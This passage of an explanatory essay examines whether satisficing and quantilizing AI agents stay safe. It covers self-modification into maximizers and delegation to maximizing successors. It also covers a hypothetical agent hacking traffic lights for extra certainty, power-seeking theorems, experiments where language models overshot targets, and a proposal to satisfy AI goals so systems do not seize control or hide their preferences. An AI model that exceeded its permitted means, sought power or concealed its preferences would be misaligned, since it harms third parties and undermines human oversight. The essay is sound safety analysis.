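She could avoid the rewrite by choosing a complete plan in advance and keeping to it. But the only plan that reaches 9 is the one a maximizer would follow. With a target of 8.5, either plan would do, and she could stay as she is. So the argument shows that a satisficer is always permitted to become a maximizer, but has a reason to do so only when its target is hard to reach otherwise. Armstrong concluded that developers should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless they find a very reliable way to rule out such changes. That is a reasonable precaution, but it goes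 further than the argument supports.

An upper limit can give a satisficer a reason not to become a maximizer. If Sally wanted an expected prize between 8 and 9, becoming a maximizer with no such limit could take her above 9 in a more generous game. Aspiration-based agents have target ranges, which give them the same kind of reason not to build an ordinary maximizer.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) studies when maximizing agents will modify themselves. They won't if they predict the effects of a change and judge those effects by their current utility function. An agent that doesn't know it can modify itself may do so by accident, and an agent that optimizes only its utility at each moment has an incentive to modify itself. Judging changes by the current utility function protects a satisficer less, because it checks only whether a change keeps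 it above its threshold, and becoming a maximizer usually does.

### Building a maximizer to do the work

A satisficer that can't change its own code might still build a separate maximizer. For example, an assistant that needs to earn €1,000 could write a trading program that earns as much as possible. The program might keep trading after the assistant has its €1,000 and has stopped monitoring it.

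Building a maximizer is a good way to pass a threshold. Taylor's reply, as MIRI describes it, is that a quantilizer has to draw its action from a base distribution. If the people whose actions make up that distribution would build a maximizer one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most one time in 100,000. This protection depends on delegation being rare. If office staff hand most tasks to an AI agent, a quantilizer that imitates them will delegate too. The base distribution would then have to separate safe helpers from dangerous ones, which the staff may not be able to do.

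*Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a successor, so the method may not last over several generations of agents. The cap keeps a dangerous successor unlikely if it was already unlikely under the base distribution, but it doesn't make the quantilizer favour successors that quantilize.

Satisficers do better on the related problem of how an agent can trust a successor whose decisions it can't predict. Bayesian decision theory handles this badly because it assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. An agent that trusts its future self merely because it trusts its own reasoning runs into contradictions. One that trusts its future self without any reason may put off a task forever, always expecting to do it later. According to *Embedded Agency*, the positive results up to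 2019 covered only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as satisficers aiming for a threshold. Those results show that a satisficer can approve a successor that meets the same standard, but not that it would reject a maximizer, which may also meet it.

### The last percentage point

A developer can make a goal satiable by capping the utility function, but an agent that maximizes expected utility will still try to be as certain as possible of reaching the cap. This is why the assistant might keep measuring the piano owner's flat. The harm this could do depends on what the agent can use to become more certain. For example, an agent might get a utility of 1 if a parcel arrives by Friday and 0 otherwise.

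Say an ordinary courier has a 99% chance of arriving in time. If the agent also breaks into the city's traffic system and turns every light green, the chance rises to 99.99%. The second plan has a higher expected utility by 0.0099, so a maximizer chooses it. An agent that is content with a 99% chance could use the ordinary courier, although the other plan would also meet its goal.

The paperclip examples in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* and its comments show that it matters what the threshold applies to.

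| Design | What satisfies it | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold on the expected number | An average of at least 9 paperclips | It may accept a tiny chance of an enormous number |
| Maximizing with a capped utility | Nothing short of certainty that it has 9 | It may count its paperclips again and again |
| Threshold on the probability | A 99% chance of at least 9 | It may use any means that reach 99% |

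The first design would count a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips as good enough because the average is 10, even though an agent that took this gamble would almost certainly end up with nothing. The capped maximizer would reject the gamble because it values any number of paperclips above 9 the same as 9.

The third design avoids both problems, but only for a single decision. A developer might also want the probability to stay above 99% afterwards. Armstrong and his readers discussed an odd problem with this requirement. New information could lower the agent's estimate, so an agent that must never let it fall below 99% could blind itself or switch itself off once it got there.

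A cap on utility has one advantage even when the agent maximizes. Once the courier offers a 99% chance, no plan can add more than 0.01 to the agent's expected utility, so a penalty of 0.02 for breaking into computer systems would deter it. With an uncapped utility function, a large enough gain could outweigh any fixed penalty. The developer still has to think of the penalty and make sure that the agent can reach 99% by ordinary means. If the best courier had only a 40% chance of arriving on time, breaking into the traffic system could add nearly 0.6, outweighing the 0.02 penalty.

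### Do satisficers seek power?

Staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping options open are useful for many goals. Some researchers therefore expect capable AI systems to seek power whatever their final goals are, an idea called instrumental convergence. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves versions of this idea for agents that maximize, then extends the results to a wide range of other decision rules.

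The argument works by counting utility functions, which Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate with the video game Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings, and death gets the 10 in only two of them. A maximizer therefore stays alive under the other four.

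The same count applies to a satisficer that picks at random among endings worth at least 5, and to an agent that ignores its utility function and picks any ending at random.

| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equal chances | Death more likely | Average chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizer | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 67% |
| Satisficer | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 67% |
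| Random choice | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 67% |

The theorem generalizes this. A decision rule is "retargetable" if changing its settings, such as swapping the utilities of two endings, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that favours death can be matched with n settings that favour survival, with no setting used twice, then at least n times as many settings favour survival as favour death. For the maximizer in Pac-Man, n is 2. If going right led to 1,000 endings instead of two, n would be 1,000.

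So a threshold doesn't remove the tendency, because it comes from there being more ways to stay alive than to die, not from maximizing. The last column of the table is the same for all three rules because averaging over every assignment of utilities treats the three endings alike, and two of the three involve survival.

That also limits what the theorem shows. An agent that picks at random counts as tending to seek power, even though it isn't trying to get anything. "Power" here means being able to reach many outcomes, so avoiding a ghost can count as seeking power, though it is far less serious than taking over a government. The count also gives every rearrangement of the utilities equal weight, but developers don't choose goals at random, and training may favour goals for which accepting shutdown is best. Turner and Tadepalli note that a trained system doesn't necessarily pursue the reward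 used to train it.

Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that power-seeking theorems don't establish the kind of instrumental convergence needed for the case that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. That case requires agents to want power and to pursue it far enough to disempower people. A result about which options most utility functions favour doesn't show that agents would do either.

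Whether the counting argument applies to a quantilizer depends largely on the base distribution. If the base gives every plan the same probability, the argument applies as before. But suppose the base comes from people who, when told to stop, comply 90% of the time and carry on in each of two ways 5% of the time. A 0.5-quantilizer then complies at least 80% of the time, however the three utilities are assigned to the three options. Swapping the utilities can't make it more likely to carry on than to stop, so it isn't retargetable in the theorem's sense.

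A quantilizer that nearly always does what people would do is harder to turn to power-seeking, but also to anything else that people rarely do. This limits its usefulness, since developers want to be able to point a system at many different tasks. Turner and Tadepalli expect useful training methods to be highly retargetable for this reason.

### Must a consistent agent maximize?

Another objection is that satisficing is unstable because it is inconsistent. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay €1 for each swap it likes. A trader can swap its juice for coffee, the coffee for tea and the tea for juice, leaving the agent with juice again but €3 poorer. Agents that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions can't lose money this way, and they choose as if maximizing expected utility. Some people conclude that any agent too clever to be exploited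 will be a maximizer or will turn itself into one.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem allows a utility function that is flat above some point. Consistency could turn Sally into a maximizer with a capped utility. She would still try to become even slightly more certain of reaching the cap, but consistency gives her no reason to want unlimited paperclips.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can rank every pair of options. An agent with incomplete preferences may be unable to rank some pairs, like the school that found Acorn and Bramble incomparable. Such an agent might seem open to exploitation. Suppose the school has an offer from Acorn that includes free fruit. It could swap that for Bramble's offer, since it doesn't prefer either, and then swap Bramble's offer for Acorn's without the fruit. It would then have a strictly worse deal than it started with.

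The school can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. It can still take Bramble, but must then refuse plain Acorn. With this rule, it can't lose out through such a series of swaps, even though it has never decided how much taste is worth giving up for a lower price.

Defenders of the original argument can reply that, after the first swap, the school acts as if it had ranked Bramble above plain Acorn. After enough such decisions, it might behave more and more like an agent with a complete ranking. But its earlier choices, not a fixed utility function, would determine that ranking. A gap in the ranking could also make an AI system safer, because a system with no preference between being left on and being shut down has no reason to give up anything to get either.

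A quantilizer departs from the theorem in a different way, because it picks at random between options it scores differently. The expected utility of a random choice is an average over the options, so it can't exceed that of the best one. By its own score, the charity's quantilizer would do better if it always sent false invoices. A discussion titled *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer* asks whether such an agent could be rewritten as a maximizer. One commenter describes a quantilizer as maximizing utility under a constraint that guards against every possible hidden cost, but doesn't see how to build that constraint into the utility function. It is sensible for the quantilizer to give up some of its score because the score may be wrong, but the theorem doesn't allow for this.

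In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues against giving an advanced AI system a single utility function. Some independent objectives need to be pursued at the same time and can't be reduced to a common measure. Ethicists have also proved that several widely accepted principles about what makes an outcome good for a population can't all hold together, so any single formula must violate at least one of them. Eckersley explores objectives that leave room for uncertainty, such as incomplete rankings. A system with such an objective would have to stop and ask in cases where a utility function would give a definite answer. This gives developers a reason to want incomplete preferences, but it doesn't prove that a powerful system would keep them.

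### Can language models hold a target?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how existing systems behave when they have to keep something at a moderate level, which the arguments above don't cover. It used two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model went through four simple simulations ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model read the history so far, including its rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

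In one simulation, each of two models had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed the quantity up and down. The models could add to the quantity but not reduce it, so they had to wait when it was too high. Both mostly succeeded.

They did much worse with two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their targets for about 40 steps, then went on adding to the second until it was more than 200 above target. In another, it began adding 15, then 20, then 25, and by the 99th step it was adding 325 at a time to a quantity almost 11,000 above its target. Adding 325 earned 325 points, but the penalty for missing the target was about 110,000.

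Another simulation had no upper target. The model could divide ten units per step between two totals, and each further unit in a total was worth less than the one before. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with a fairly even split but soon put everything into the first total, finishing with 1,076 there and 154 in the other. Under the reward formula, this result earns about 254 points, while equal totals would earn about 337. Those figures leave out a penalty for imbalance, which had reached 460 points per step by the end. Telling the models to keep the totals balanced helped but didn't stop the failures.

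Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the failures resemble runaway optimization but make no firm claim about the cause. The models' input showed that they were losing points, so they weren't successfully maximizing their reward. A likelier explanation for some runs, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider, is that a language model tends to continue patterns in its own earlier output. The series 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, for example, looks like counting in fives. Copying such a pattern would still be dangerous in a system that controlled a pump or a budget, but it would need a different remedy. Giving the model a shorter history might help, though it would do little about a learned drive to maximize.

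The experiment shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how common they are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected runs to illustrate each type of failure and didn't report overall rates. In some runs the models did well throughout. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, which may hold two targets without difficulty.

*SimulCost* (2026) provides newer evidence about when models stop searching. It tested language models on choosing settings for physics simulations, where a finer simulation is more accurate but takes more computing time. Some models found settings that were accurate enough but kept looking for the best ones, although their instructions said that every attempt added to the total computing time. Others chose far more detail than the task needed. Sometimes a model made the opposite mistake, accepting the first result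 that passed the accuracy check and missing a solution that needed less computing time. Expert reviewers, who identified these patterns by reading the models' reasoning, concluded that the models could not reliably tell when a result was good enough to stop. An instruction to satisfice may therefore fail even when a model has no goal that calls for doing more.

### Giving an AI system what it wants

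A 2026 proposal suggests that developers could satisfy some of the goals an AI system may have picked up by accident, if those goals are satiable and take few resources to satisfy. The proposal compares this to feeding a hungry person, who might otherwise steal food but after eating has no need to and can think about other things.

The main example is a system that wants a high reward for each task. Developers would promise it nearly the maximum reward unless they caught it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. If the system cares only that someone calculates an update to its model using that reward, developers could do the calculation without ever deploying the updated model. Doing this for every output would raise the cost of running the system by about 70%.

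The reasoning is similar to that for a capped utility function. A system that already has 99% of what it wants can gain very little by taking control, and it could lose everything if it failed. If it fully trusts the promise, it should rebel only if it is more than 99% sure of success. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that developers will keep their word, this threshold falls to about 79%. Developers therefore have a practical reason to be honest with AI systems, because each broken promise weakens the arrangement.

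The proposal lists serious limits. It doesn't work on a system that is confident it could take over, so it is meant for systems that are not yet far more capable than people. It could also backfire if a system acts mostly on a desire for reward but has a weaker desire for long-term power, because satisfying the first could leave the second to drive its behavior. Developers would need good evidence that the system had no desire for such power, which is already one of the hardest things to check.

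Developers would also have to find out what the system wants. Under the proposal, they would offer it choices between a guaranteed reward and a gamble, raising the guaranteed amount until it stopped gambling. But a system might hide its preferences because it expected developers to disapprove or didn't believe they would deliver the reward. When asked what it wanted, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own.

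A satisfied system might also put less effort into its work. Developers could train it to try harder, but the training might raise its aspiration level, as Simon thought happens in people, so that the old reward no longer satisfied it. The developers would then have to find a new reward, or discover that nothing they could easily provide was enough.
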